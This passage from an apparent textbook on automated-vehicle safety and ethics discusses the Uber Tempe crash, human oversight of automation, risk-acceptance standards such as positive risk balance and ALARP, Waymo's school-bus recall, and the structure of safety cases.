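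The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², the most that the software allowed itself, the car needed about 28 metres to stop. But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
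| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
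| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber's engineers deliberately programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard because they worried that false alarms would make it brake violently. The delay gave the car time to check the danger or the operator time to take over, but the car did not signal to the operator that it was waiting. If, after that second, the software could not avoid a crash within its braking limits, it did not brake hard even to reduce the speed of impact.

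When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. The stopping-distance formula gives 27 metres for braking at 7 m/s², but only 21 at 9 m/s², which police measurements showed the car could reach on that road. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so full braking might not have prevented the collision, but the car would have hit her at much less than the actual 39 miles per hour.

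Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She had been looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

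Uber had also removed other protections. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking system whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, and although supervisors rarely watched the videos, in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones.

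### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign legal blame.

Prosecutors divided responsibility much more sharply. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, and in March 2019 it found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

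A person in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest an automated machine may take the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

Tempe fits this description only partly. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to the alarm, which came a fifth of a second before impact. But there is good reason to blame Vasquez, because her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm, and she had chosen to watch a television show.

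It is not a good reason to blame only her. Uber had designed a car that left emergencies to its operator, removed the colleague who might have noticed her distraction, and seldom checked the recordings. It knew other operators had used their phones. A criminal conviction requires more than a bad management decision, so the prosecutors may have been right about the law. But if the public learns only that a distracted driver caused a death, companies have less reason to change the arrangements that made her distraction so dangerous.

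Doctors using the AI Clinician could be in a similar position. Others may blame them for ignoring the data if they override its advice and the patient dies, or for trusting a machine if they follow bad advice.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what kind of control people must have over an automated system to be responsible for it. They call it "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. In their account, nobody has to be operating the system directly, but two conditions must be met.

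The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the morally relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A van meets this condition to the extent that it slows down when a careful person would see a reason to. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

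Uber's car failed the tracking condition. The risk of hitting Herzberg was a reason to slow down, regardless of whether she was near a crosswalk or the software classified her as a bicycle. The car did respond to the engineers' wish to avoid unnecessary braking, but that wish took priority even when a person was in front of the car.

Tracing is harder to judge because the relevant knowledge was divided. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and knew she had to watch the road, but she could not tell when the car was suppressing its brakes. The engineers who designed the suppression knew safety would depend on the operator. Managers knew that each car had only one operator and that some operators used their phones. The NTSB found that Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. A manager with that job might have put these facts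 together.

Matthias's argument therefore does not excuse Uber. Perhaps nobody could have predicted how the software would classify a woman pushing a bicycle, but people chose to have it discard her earlier positions, to suppress the brakes and to rely on a single operator. The published evidence supports blaming the company more clearly than any particular engineer, because it does not establish what each engineer knew.

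The two conditions help identify where control was missing, but they do not specify how much control is enough. Every real system misses some reasons that a careful person would notice. Somebody also has to decide which reasons count when a passenger's comfort conflicts with a pedestrian's safety.

### How well people supervise machines

A company can appear to meet the tracing condition by putting a person in charge of watching the machine. But this arrangement meets the condition only if people can do that job. After reviewing research on industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, the NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at it. They also get worse at noticing failures as the failures become rarer.

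Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. An operator who supervises it for 40 hours a week will see one about every six months. If engineers make the system ten times safer, the same operator will see one about every five years, and will have had almost no practice when it happens.

People may also trust a machine they have seen fail. The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had already malfunctioned, but every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe route. Htin also cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The pilots did not monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned, and could not recover once the autopilot disengaged.

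These cases illustrate why an overseer might fail, but they do not measure how often overseers catch a machine's errors. People following a robot out of a building have a different task from an operator watching a road, and a single air crash cannot show how often pilots notice a fault in time. A company that relies on human oversight should therefore measure it, for example by introducing simulated errors on a test track and recording how many each operator catches and how quickly.

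Htin argues that negligence law should stop treating the mere presence of a human as a precaution. He uses the Hand test, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a hospital buys an AI system because it finds tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot check its findings by looking at the same image. In Htin's terms, the burden of that precaution approaches infinity. He proposes to replace it with three duties:

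- Companies that use AI must design the overseer's job around what people can do. The system should show when it is uncertain, and overseers should practise dealing with its failures. Some systems should deliberately slow people down, for example by making a judge write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score.
- Developers must show that their system is technically robust. If it causes harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk management standard.
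- Both must monitor the system after release, correct known weaknesses and report serious failures to a central database.

Under the duty to design a workable job, a court would have looked at Uber's own decisions. A second operator and regular checks of the videos were precautions with a definite cost. After the crash, Uber introduced a second operator and live monitoring of operators' attention. The presumption about unexplained harm would have mattered less, because investigators could explain the Tempe crash almost second by second.

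Slowing people down suits a judge, or a doctor who has time to write down a dose before seeing the AI Clinician's recommendation, but it cannot help a driver who has one second to act. The better precaution for that driver is a car that brakes by itself, as Uber's cars began to do after the crash.

### Deciding in advance what the machine should do

Burton and colleagues try to reduce the responsibility gap before the machine is built. Their method, reflective equilibrium, comes mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. People start with judgements about particular cases, compare them with their general principles and factual beliefs, and revise whichever seems least defensible until they all fit together.

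For an automated vehicle, the people making these judgements would include engineers, lawyers and others who know city driving, and none of them should gain personally from the result. Simulations would generate difficult situations, such as ones where harm is likely whatever the vehicle does, and replay them with different speeds and distances. The group would agree on how the vehicle should behave in each, and these decisions would become reference cases for the specification.

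Burton and colleagues exclude the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between killing five people and killing one. Designers try to avoid such dilemmas through cautious driving, and they cannot list in advance every detail that might affect the right choice. A more useful question is whether to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle.

Uber's braking rule shows how the method could work. The engineers might begin with the judgement that a car should not brake violently for a false alarm. This conflicts with the principle that a car should be cautious when something in its path might be a person. They need to know how often false alarms occur, how quickly operators react and whether a lower speed would make hard braking less necessary. They could reconcile the judgement with the principle by making the car drive more slowly and letting it brake. After the crash, Uber limited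 its tests to 25 miles per hour and stopped suppressing braking, and it reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms.

The procedure addresses both conditions for blame, control and knowledge. If the makers have deliberately chosen how the car should behave in an emergency, its behaviour reflects their intentions more closely, so they have more control over it. They also understand the likely consequences better, and can less easily claim afterwards that nobody had thought about them.

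The agreed behaviour does not cover everything the car may do, because a neural network can depart from it. Burton and colleagues accept that their method leaves open who is responsible for events after the design stage. They also say the method needs firm time limits and, ideally, supervision by regulators, most of whom would have to change considerably to provide it.

A group can also agree on something that is consistent but wrong. Suppressing the brakes made sense if the operator was always watching, and Uber's engineers could have defended the two decisions together. To challenge them, somebody would have had to ask how often operators looked away. Uber's cameras had recorded when they did, but hardly anyone had watched the videos.

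## How safe is safe enough, and who may decide

Uber's engineers accepted some danger to pedestrians in exchange for fewer false alarms, and Elaine Herzberg had no say in it. The parcel company must similarly decide how hard its van should be ready to brake, how many unlikely events the safety filter should allow for, and how much risk may remain when the van goes into service. Engineers can estimate the results of each choice, but they cannot calculate which results are acceptable.

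### Safer than a human driver

A common answer is a *positive risk balance*, which requires a system to cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the idea to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 made a positive balance a condition for licensing automated vehicles. The commission accepted risks that technology cannot remove, as long as the balance is positive.

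Supporters of early release argue that delay costs lives. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year on a country's delivery routes, and automated vans would kill 90. If the government waits five years for vans that would kill only 50 a year, 50 more people die during the wait than if it had released the first vans immediately. The vans may also improve faster once on the road. Koopman and Widen credit a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, of the research organisation RAND, with popularising the view that vehicles only 10 per cent safer than human drivers should be released.

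A bolder version of the argument would justify releasing vans that are at first more dangerous than human drivers. If they killed 110 people a year for two years, and this experience brought the safer model forward by one year, early release would cause 20 extra deaths and prevent 50. But the 50 depend on a forecast, and most of the people who died would not have benefited. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". Medical trials do expose people to real risks for hypothetical benefits, but those people have volunteered.

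The milder argument avoids this problem if the vans are 10 per cent safer, but that is very hard to establish. Demonstrating even a 20 per cent reduction in deaths would take about 11 billion miles of driving. The comparison also has to be between similar roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest.

Differences between vehicles can distort a comparison of human and computer drivers. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes a year in older vans and 80 in new vans with automatic emergency braking, while a computer driver has 90 in the new vans. The company can truthfully claim 10 per cent fewer crashes than in the older vans, although its computer drives worse than a person would in the same van. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis estimating that early users of a human-supervised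 driving feature had an 11 per cent higher crash rate with it on than with it off.

### How much safer do people want machines to be?

The public may not accept a machine that is only slightly safer than a person. Koopman and Widen cite a 2019 paper by Liu, Yang and Xu, who found that people might tolerate self-driving vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that the vehicles would have to be about 100 times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

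Waymo's reported rate of injury crashes is already between a fifth and a sixth of its human benchmark. Nobody could demonstrate a hundredfold reduction in deaths before release, because the test would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, compared with 275 million to show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. A government that insisted on such proof would block vehicles that could already prevent most deaths.

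One study is weak evidence of what people in different countries want, and their answers may change once they have used the vehicles or read about a crash. Passengers choose to accept a robotaxi's risk, but pedestrians do not. Wanting a large safety margin can also be reasonable, because people may distrust a company's figures and a single faulty update could cause many crashes before the company withdraws it.

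### What an average leaves out

Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. They add several conditions:

- The vehicles must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, such as children, cyclists or people with disabilities.
- They must almost never drive in a way that would be negligent for a human, and they must be good at avoiding crashes that others would cause.
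- The manufacturer should follow the industry's own safety standards, which US law does not require.
- No single behaviour may carry an unreasonable risk, however good the average is.
- The company must address questions of fairness, such as whether it tests prototypes in disadvantaged districts or lets a test driver take the blame for its own decisions.

The researcher Noah Goodall illustrates the first condition with vehicles that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians face more risk while people in cars get the benefit. A strict ban on shifting risk in this way could prevent those 900 lives from being saved, and Koopman and Widen accept that such a ban may limit the benefits of automation. A manufacturer will often have a better option, such as making the vehicles drive more slowly near pedestrians.

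The ban would also be hard to enforce. If officials checked 20 groups for an increase in crashes, each at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they should expect about one false alarm even if no group was worse off. A small group, such as wheelchair users, might have too few crashes for officials to detect a real increase.

Koopman and Widen do not let good statistics excuse negligence, here or in their "computer driver" proposal. A vehicle can also be dangerous without being at fault. If a robotaxi often brakes for no visible reason, other cars may hit it from behind twice as often as they hit cars with human drivers, and the law may blame the other driver every time. Koopman and Widen therefore want manufacturers to show an improvement both in the crashes their vehicles cause and in all crashes involving their vehicles.

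One argument for having manufacturers follow standards is that evidence about deaths takes so long to collect. However, existing standards offer less assurance for a neural network than for ordinary software.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

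Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. Software released in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

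*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, including some after the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes one on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

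In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The school-bus violations did not affect that figure because the cars hit nobody. A regulator who looked only at injuries would have had no reason to act, even though one car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

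Waymo also claimed to be better than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis*, the company said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Waymo's cars committed 23 in about half a school year, which suggests about 46 in a full year. On these figures, its cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Even if they did, the law requires every driver to stop, and other drivers' violations are no defence.

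A crash in Santa Monica, California, raised a similar question. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near her school after she ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. But a careful driver who saw other children and a crossing guard might already have been driving more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools.

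### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a test that does not depend on human drivers. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

The leading case on "reasonably practicable" is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which a miner's widow brought under the Coal Mines Act 1911. The Act required mine owners to make the roof and sides of underground roads secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary, explains that an owner who failed to do this could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could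 leave out a measure only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the risk and this sacrifice, with the risk insignificant by comparison.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, expresses this as a calculation in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. An employer divides the cost of a measure by its benefit, and can reject the measure only if the result is greater than a "disproportion factor".

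Suppose sensors costing $10 million would prevent $5.2 million of expected harm in the parcel company's fleet. Neither a plain cost-benefit test nor the Hand test for negligence would require them, because they cost more than the harm they prevent. But the cost is only about 1.9 times the benefit, so with a disproportion factor of 3, the company must fit the sensors. The same would be true at any price up to $15.6 million.

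HSE has no fixed formula for the factor. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors start with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The sensors would be required with any of these factors.

One reason to favour safety in this way is that the company keeps the money it saves while other people bear the risk. Another is that the company may underestimate rare failures. The main objection is that the money could do more good elsewhere. Spending $10 million to prevent 0.4 deaths amounts to $25 million per death prevented, and measures that cost $13 million per death prevented would prevent almost twice as many for the same money. This objection matters to a government with a fixed safety budget, but it is less persuasive from a company that would keep the difference.

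The legal basis is also somewhat doubtful. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act. However, the House of Lords applied a similar balance under that Act in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), weighing the likelihood of a risk against the cost and other means of removing it.

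ALARP and a positive risk balance can give opposite answers. A van ten times safer than a human driver still fails ALARP if the company has left out a cheap improvement. A van less safe than a human driver might pass if every improvement is far too expensive, unless the regulator also caps the risk. ALARP also depends on estimating how much harm a measure would prevent. If engineers cannot estimate the probability of a rare network failure to within a factor of ten, a disproportion factor of 3 may be too small to cover their error.

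### When may one person put another at risk?

None of these tests explains why the parcel company may endanger people who never order a parcel. Philosophers including Hansson, Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff have studied when it is right to impose a risk on others. Banning all such risks is unworkable, because even a careful drive to the shops puts other people at some risk.

Utilitarians would allow a risk if its total expected benefit to everyone exceeds the total expected harm. This supports releasing vans as soon as they save lives, and it gives engineers something to calculate. But the totals don't show who gains and who loses. In Goodall's example, a utilitarian would count 900 lives saved and would not regret that danger shifted to pedestrians. Utilitarians can answer that most people are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others, so the gains and losses even out, but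 they don't even out for someone who never travels by car.

Contractualists ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the risk. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an arrangement is justified if nobody seeking terms that others could also accept would have good reason to refuse it. This explains the objection to shifting risk onto vulnerable people, since a group that loses so that others can gain has good reason to refuse.

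Contractualism has difficulty with small risks to many people. Suppose the vans give each of a city's two million residents a one-in-a-million chance of being killed each year. If the residents compare that chance with the benefit of cheaper deliveries, perhaps none of them has a strong complaint. But about two of them will die each year, and their complaint outweighs that benefit. If we judge complaints by the risk each person faces, contractualism comes close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but if we judge them by the deaths that result, it may forbid almost all driving.

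A third view is that people may be exposed only to risks they have consented to. A passenger can consent by getting into a robotaxi. The company cannot ask every pedestrian, and if it could, one refusal would keep its vehicles out of the whole city. Porter and colleagues suggest that trustworthy regulators could consent for people who cannot be asked. This is practical, but a regulator's permission differs from a person's own consent, especially if that person objects.

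### The PRAISE argument

Porter and colleagues combine parts of these answers in PRAISE, a template for arguing that a particular use of an AI system is ethically acceptable, meaning that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to use it. The argument rests on four principles taken from medical ethics: the system should bring benefits, cause no unjustified harm, respect people's control over their own lives, and distribute all of this fairly. A further principle, transparency, lets others check the evidence.

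The team behind a system first lists its benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom for each group affected. For the parcel company, part of the list might be:

| Group | Benefit | Risk or loss | What the company might have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Cheaper deliveries | Loss of privacy | Limit the data it keeps |
| Pedestrians who order nothing | Safer streets, if the vans drive better than people | Collisions, and cameras that record them | Show that the streets are safer, or provide another benefit |
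| Delivery drivers | None | Loss of their jobs | Retrain them or offer other work |

The team then looks for unfair combinations of risk and benefit, an idea that Porter and colleagues take from Hansson. No group should bear risk without any benefit, and a group that benefits only slightly should receive compensation. If the company cannot correct an unfair combination, it should not use the vans. The team also checks whether the vans would worsen existing inequalities, for example if people with disabilities could not collect parcels from them.

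Finally, specialists and the people affected, or their representatives, use reflective equilibrium, which Burton and colleagues also recommend, to discuss what remains. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be properly represented and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion from serving the most powerful.

PRAISE makes it difficult to hide a group that only loses. But the paper illustrates it with an imaginary robotaxi service and leaves trials on real systems for later. It offers no agreed way to measure losses such as anxiety or reduced privacy, and it leaves open whether the list should include, for instance, future generations or the workers who label training images. The discussion is meant to end when nobody has to make an "unpalatable" compromise, so one stubborn participant could block an agreement that is fair to everyone else.

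### Who should decide?

Engineers will make many of these decisions in practice, because they choose the settings. They can estimate how many people a setting endangers, but that does not give them the authority to decide how many is acceptable. Their employer also gains from a lenient answer. Before Waymo's safety board decided on the school-bus recall, it looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, although the law makes no allowance for how often they do.

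Regulators can set one level of safety for every company and explain it in public. HSE (1988) wrote its guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power after the head of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended them. In the United States, vehicles don't need safety approval before release, and NHTSA mostly responds to particular dangerous behaviours afterwards. Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned cars that might enter closed motorway construction zones or drive into standing water. In both cases, Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

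Courts can consider details that no regulator foresaw, and they hear directly from the person harmed. But a negligence claim requires an injury. The Austin violations injured nobody, so no one could claim damages for the danger to the students.

The people exposed to a risk may notice it first. Austin's school district recorded the violations with cameras on its buses and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Waymo refused the district's request, according to CBS News. The district had evidence and spoke for the children at risk, but it could not make Waymo stop.

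Giving everyone exposed to the risk a veto would go too far, because a few objectors could keep out vehicles that would make their streets safer. Legislators could instead set the overall level of risk and the specific duties, and give local authorities a narrower power to suspend vehicles. An authority that documented repeated breaches could suspend the vehicles at the times and places where the breaches occurred, until the company showed the regulator that its fix worked.

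In Austin, this would have stopped Waymo's service for a few hours on school days. Children would not necessarily have been safer, because some passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who also pass school buses. The power would also need a time limit, or a local authority could use a few minor breaches to keep the vehicles out permanently. Koopman and Widen leave open whether higher levels of government should be able to overrule such local restrictions.

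## The safety case as the place where the parts meet

Whoever decides whether a vehicle is safe enough has to weigh very different kinds of evidence, such as a braking proof, a crash rate and a court's idea of careful driving. These support the same conclusion only if somebody explains how they fit together. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument that UL 4600 requires for autonomous vehicles.

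For conventional equipment, a standard lists the measures that engineers must take at each integrity level, and its writers have already judged that those measures are enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) argues that such lists do not suit learned components. At the strictest level the paper considers, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Image classifiers commonly misclassify between one in ten and one in 1,000 images, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. Developers therefore have to argue that their chosen measures are enough for their particular system.

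### A small case for a robotaxi

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* is a record of something that people have observed, measured or proved. An *argument* explains why some evidence, or a group of smaller claims, establishes a larger claim. Together they usually form a tree, with evidence at the bottom and a claim about the whole system at the top. Most steps also depend on *assumptions*, which need their own support.

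Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in one mapped district, by day, at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its top claim is that the cars are acceptably safe for pedestrians there. It divides this into five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops short of anyone in its path whom its network reports at least 22.5 metres ahead | A proof about the safety filter | The brakes respond within half a second and slow the car by at least 4 m/s², and the person does not move towards it |
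| On 99 per cent of journeys, the network never overestimates a pedestrian's distance by more than 5 metres (missing someone counts as a larger error) | Errors measured on 999 journeys | New journeys are like the measured ones |
| The cars injure pedestrians less than half as often as human drivers do | 17.5 million consecutive miles without an injured pedestrian | The software, streets and conditions stay the same, and the human benchmark is right |
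| The cars treat pedestrians as a careful and competent driver would | Assessors' judgements of staged encounters | The encounters are typical, and a court would judge them similarly |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A regulator's decision, after consulting the people exposed | The regulator had accurate figures, and the people consulted spoke for the others |

The 22.5 metres consist of 5 metres before the brakes respond, 12.5 metres of braking and 5 metres for the network's error. The mileage comes from the test-length formula. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have had an injury crash with a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. Half that rate is one crash every 5.8 million miles, and the test must cover three times that distance, or about 17.4 million miles.

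The company needs all five claims. The proof does not cover a child who steps out 10 metres ahead, but a careful driver would already have slowed down beside the parked cars. The perception bound leaves out one journey in 100, and only the road statistics bound the risk on those journeys. Good statistics do not excuse careless driving, and no measurement settles how much risk is acceptable.

The argument also needs a *side claim* that these five claims are enough. A reviewer who remembers the Cruise crash could challenge it, because none of the five specifically covers what the car does after hitting someone. This challenge is a *defeater*, a reason why the argument might fail. Without changing the rest of the case, the company could answer it by adding a sixth claim that, after a collision, the car stays still until a remote operator confirms it is safe to move.

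Other defeaters affect several parts of the safety case at once. Suppose the network often misses people when the sun is low, and the company made its 999 measured journeys between May and August. The perception bound then doesn't apply to winter journeys, because they differ from the measured ones. The filter proof is still mathematically correct, but the filter can't brake for someone the network never reports. If the cars also drove most of their 17.5 million miles in summer, the crash rate is poor evidence about winter. A careful driver slows down when dazzled, but the robotaxi may not detect that it is dazzled. The regulator also accepted a risk that the company had calculated from summer data.

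A single problem, low sun, has weakened all five claims, although their evidence came from mathematicians, test drivers, assessors and officials. The company could restrict the service to hours when the sun is high and check that its evidence covers those hours. If it adds a laser sensor instead, it has changed the system and must determine how many of the miles already driven still count as evidence.

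### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way of building safety cases, meant to expose such defeaters early. In many existing cases, the smaller claims strongly support the larger one without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Engineers who cannot yet close a gap mark it with an unsupported side claim, which stays in the case as a reminder.

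They allow only five basic kinds of step:

- *Concretion* makes a claim precise, as when "by day" becomes "with the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon".
- *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, such as the five in the table.
- *Calculation* derives one value from others, as with the 22.5 metres.
- *Evidence incorporation* moves from a record to the fact it establishes, for example from vehicle logs to the number of miles driven.
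- *Substitution* replaces one claim with another, usually by applying a theory. The test-length formula takes the company from miles without an injury to a limit on the injury rate.

Substitution often hides a weak point, because engineers can seldom measure exactly what they want to know. The table specifies *consecutive* miles for this reason. Even a dangerous fleet would eventually accumulate 17.5 million miles without an injury if the company could leave out the journeys in which someone was hurt.

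Evidence must also discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The result is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the robotaxi passes 1,000 simulated crossings, all in good light. A safe car might have a 99 per cent chance of passing them all, and a car blinded by low sun a 95 per cent chance. The result is only 0.02, despite the number of tests. A trial with dummies on a December afternoon, which a safe car would pass 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 10 per cent, gives 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to invented probabilities, but the comparison still makes engineers ask whether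 an unsafe car would have passed too.

Their test for a finished case is *indefeasibility*. The engineers must have dealt with every doubt they found, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. They may leave a smaller doubt unresolved if they have examined and consciously accepted it.

This is very demanding for a robotaxi. If rare hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, as Koopman and Widen suspect, engineers should expect to have missed some. They could still meet the test with a top claim that accepts a certain rate of harm from unidentified hazards, using road statistics as evidence that the rate is no higher. But the case would then depend heavily on the miles driven being representative.

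### Putting a number on confidence

The 17.5 million miles give 95 per cent confidence that the injury rate is below half the human rate, and more than 99 per cent confidence that it is below the human rate. Both figures account only for chance. They leave out the doubt about whether summer miles are relevant to winter, which no formula quantifies.

Engineers can estimate their confidence in a safety case's top claim from their confidence in the claims that support it. If they are 95 per cent sure of each of five independent claims, they can be 77 per cent sure of the top claim (0.95⁵). If the claims might fail together, they can add the five doubts of 5 per cent and be at least 75 per cent sure. Bloomfield and Rushby consider adding doubts sound but often very conservative. With 20 such claims, multiplication gives 36 per cent and addition gives no assurance.

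Critics doubt that such numbers mean much. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. They altered the methods' own examples and showed that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this evidence but attribute the problem to mixing probability with logic. They would first check that the argument is deductive and only then combine the confidence in its parts.

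Their approach stops a high number from hiding a gap in the logic, but it does not improve the starting estimates. An engineer who has never thought of low sun will be too confident in several claims at once, and neither multiplying nor adding the estimates will reveal the mistake. The estimates are more useful for comparison. If raising confidence in one claim from 80 to 95 per cent would improve the top claim more than any other change, the company knows where to spend its testing budget. The accuracy of the resulting number matters more if engineers use it as the prior in conservative Bayesian inference.

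### Nimrod and confirmation bias

People who build a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. Some critics consider this confirmation bias a widespread weakness of safety cases. Their best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

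The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up most of the Nimrod's safety case. An official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified".

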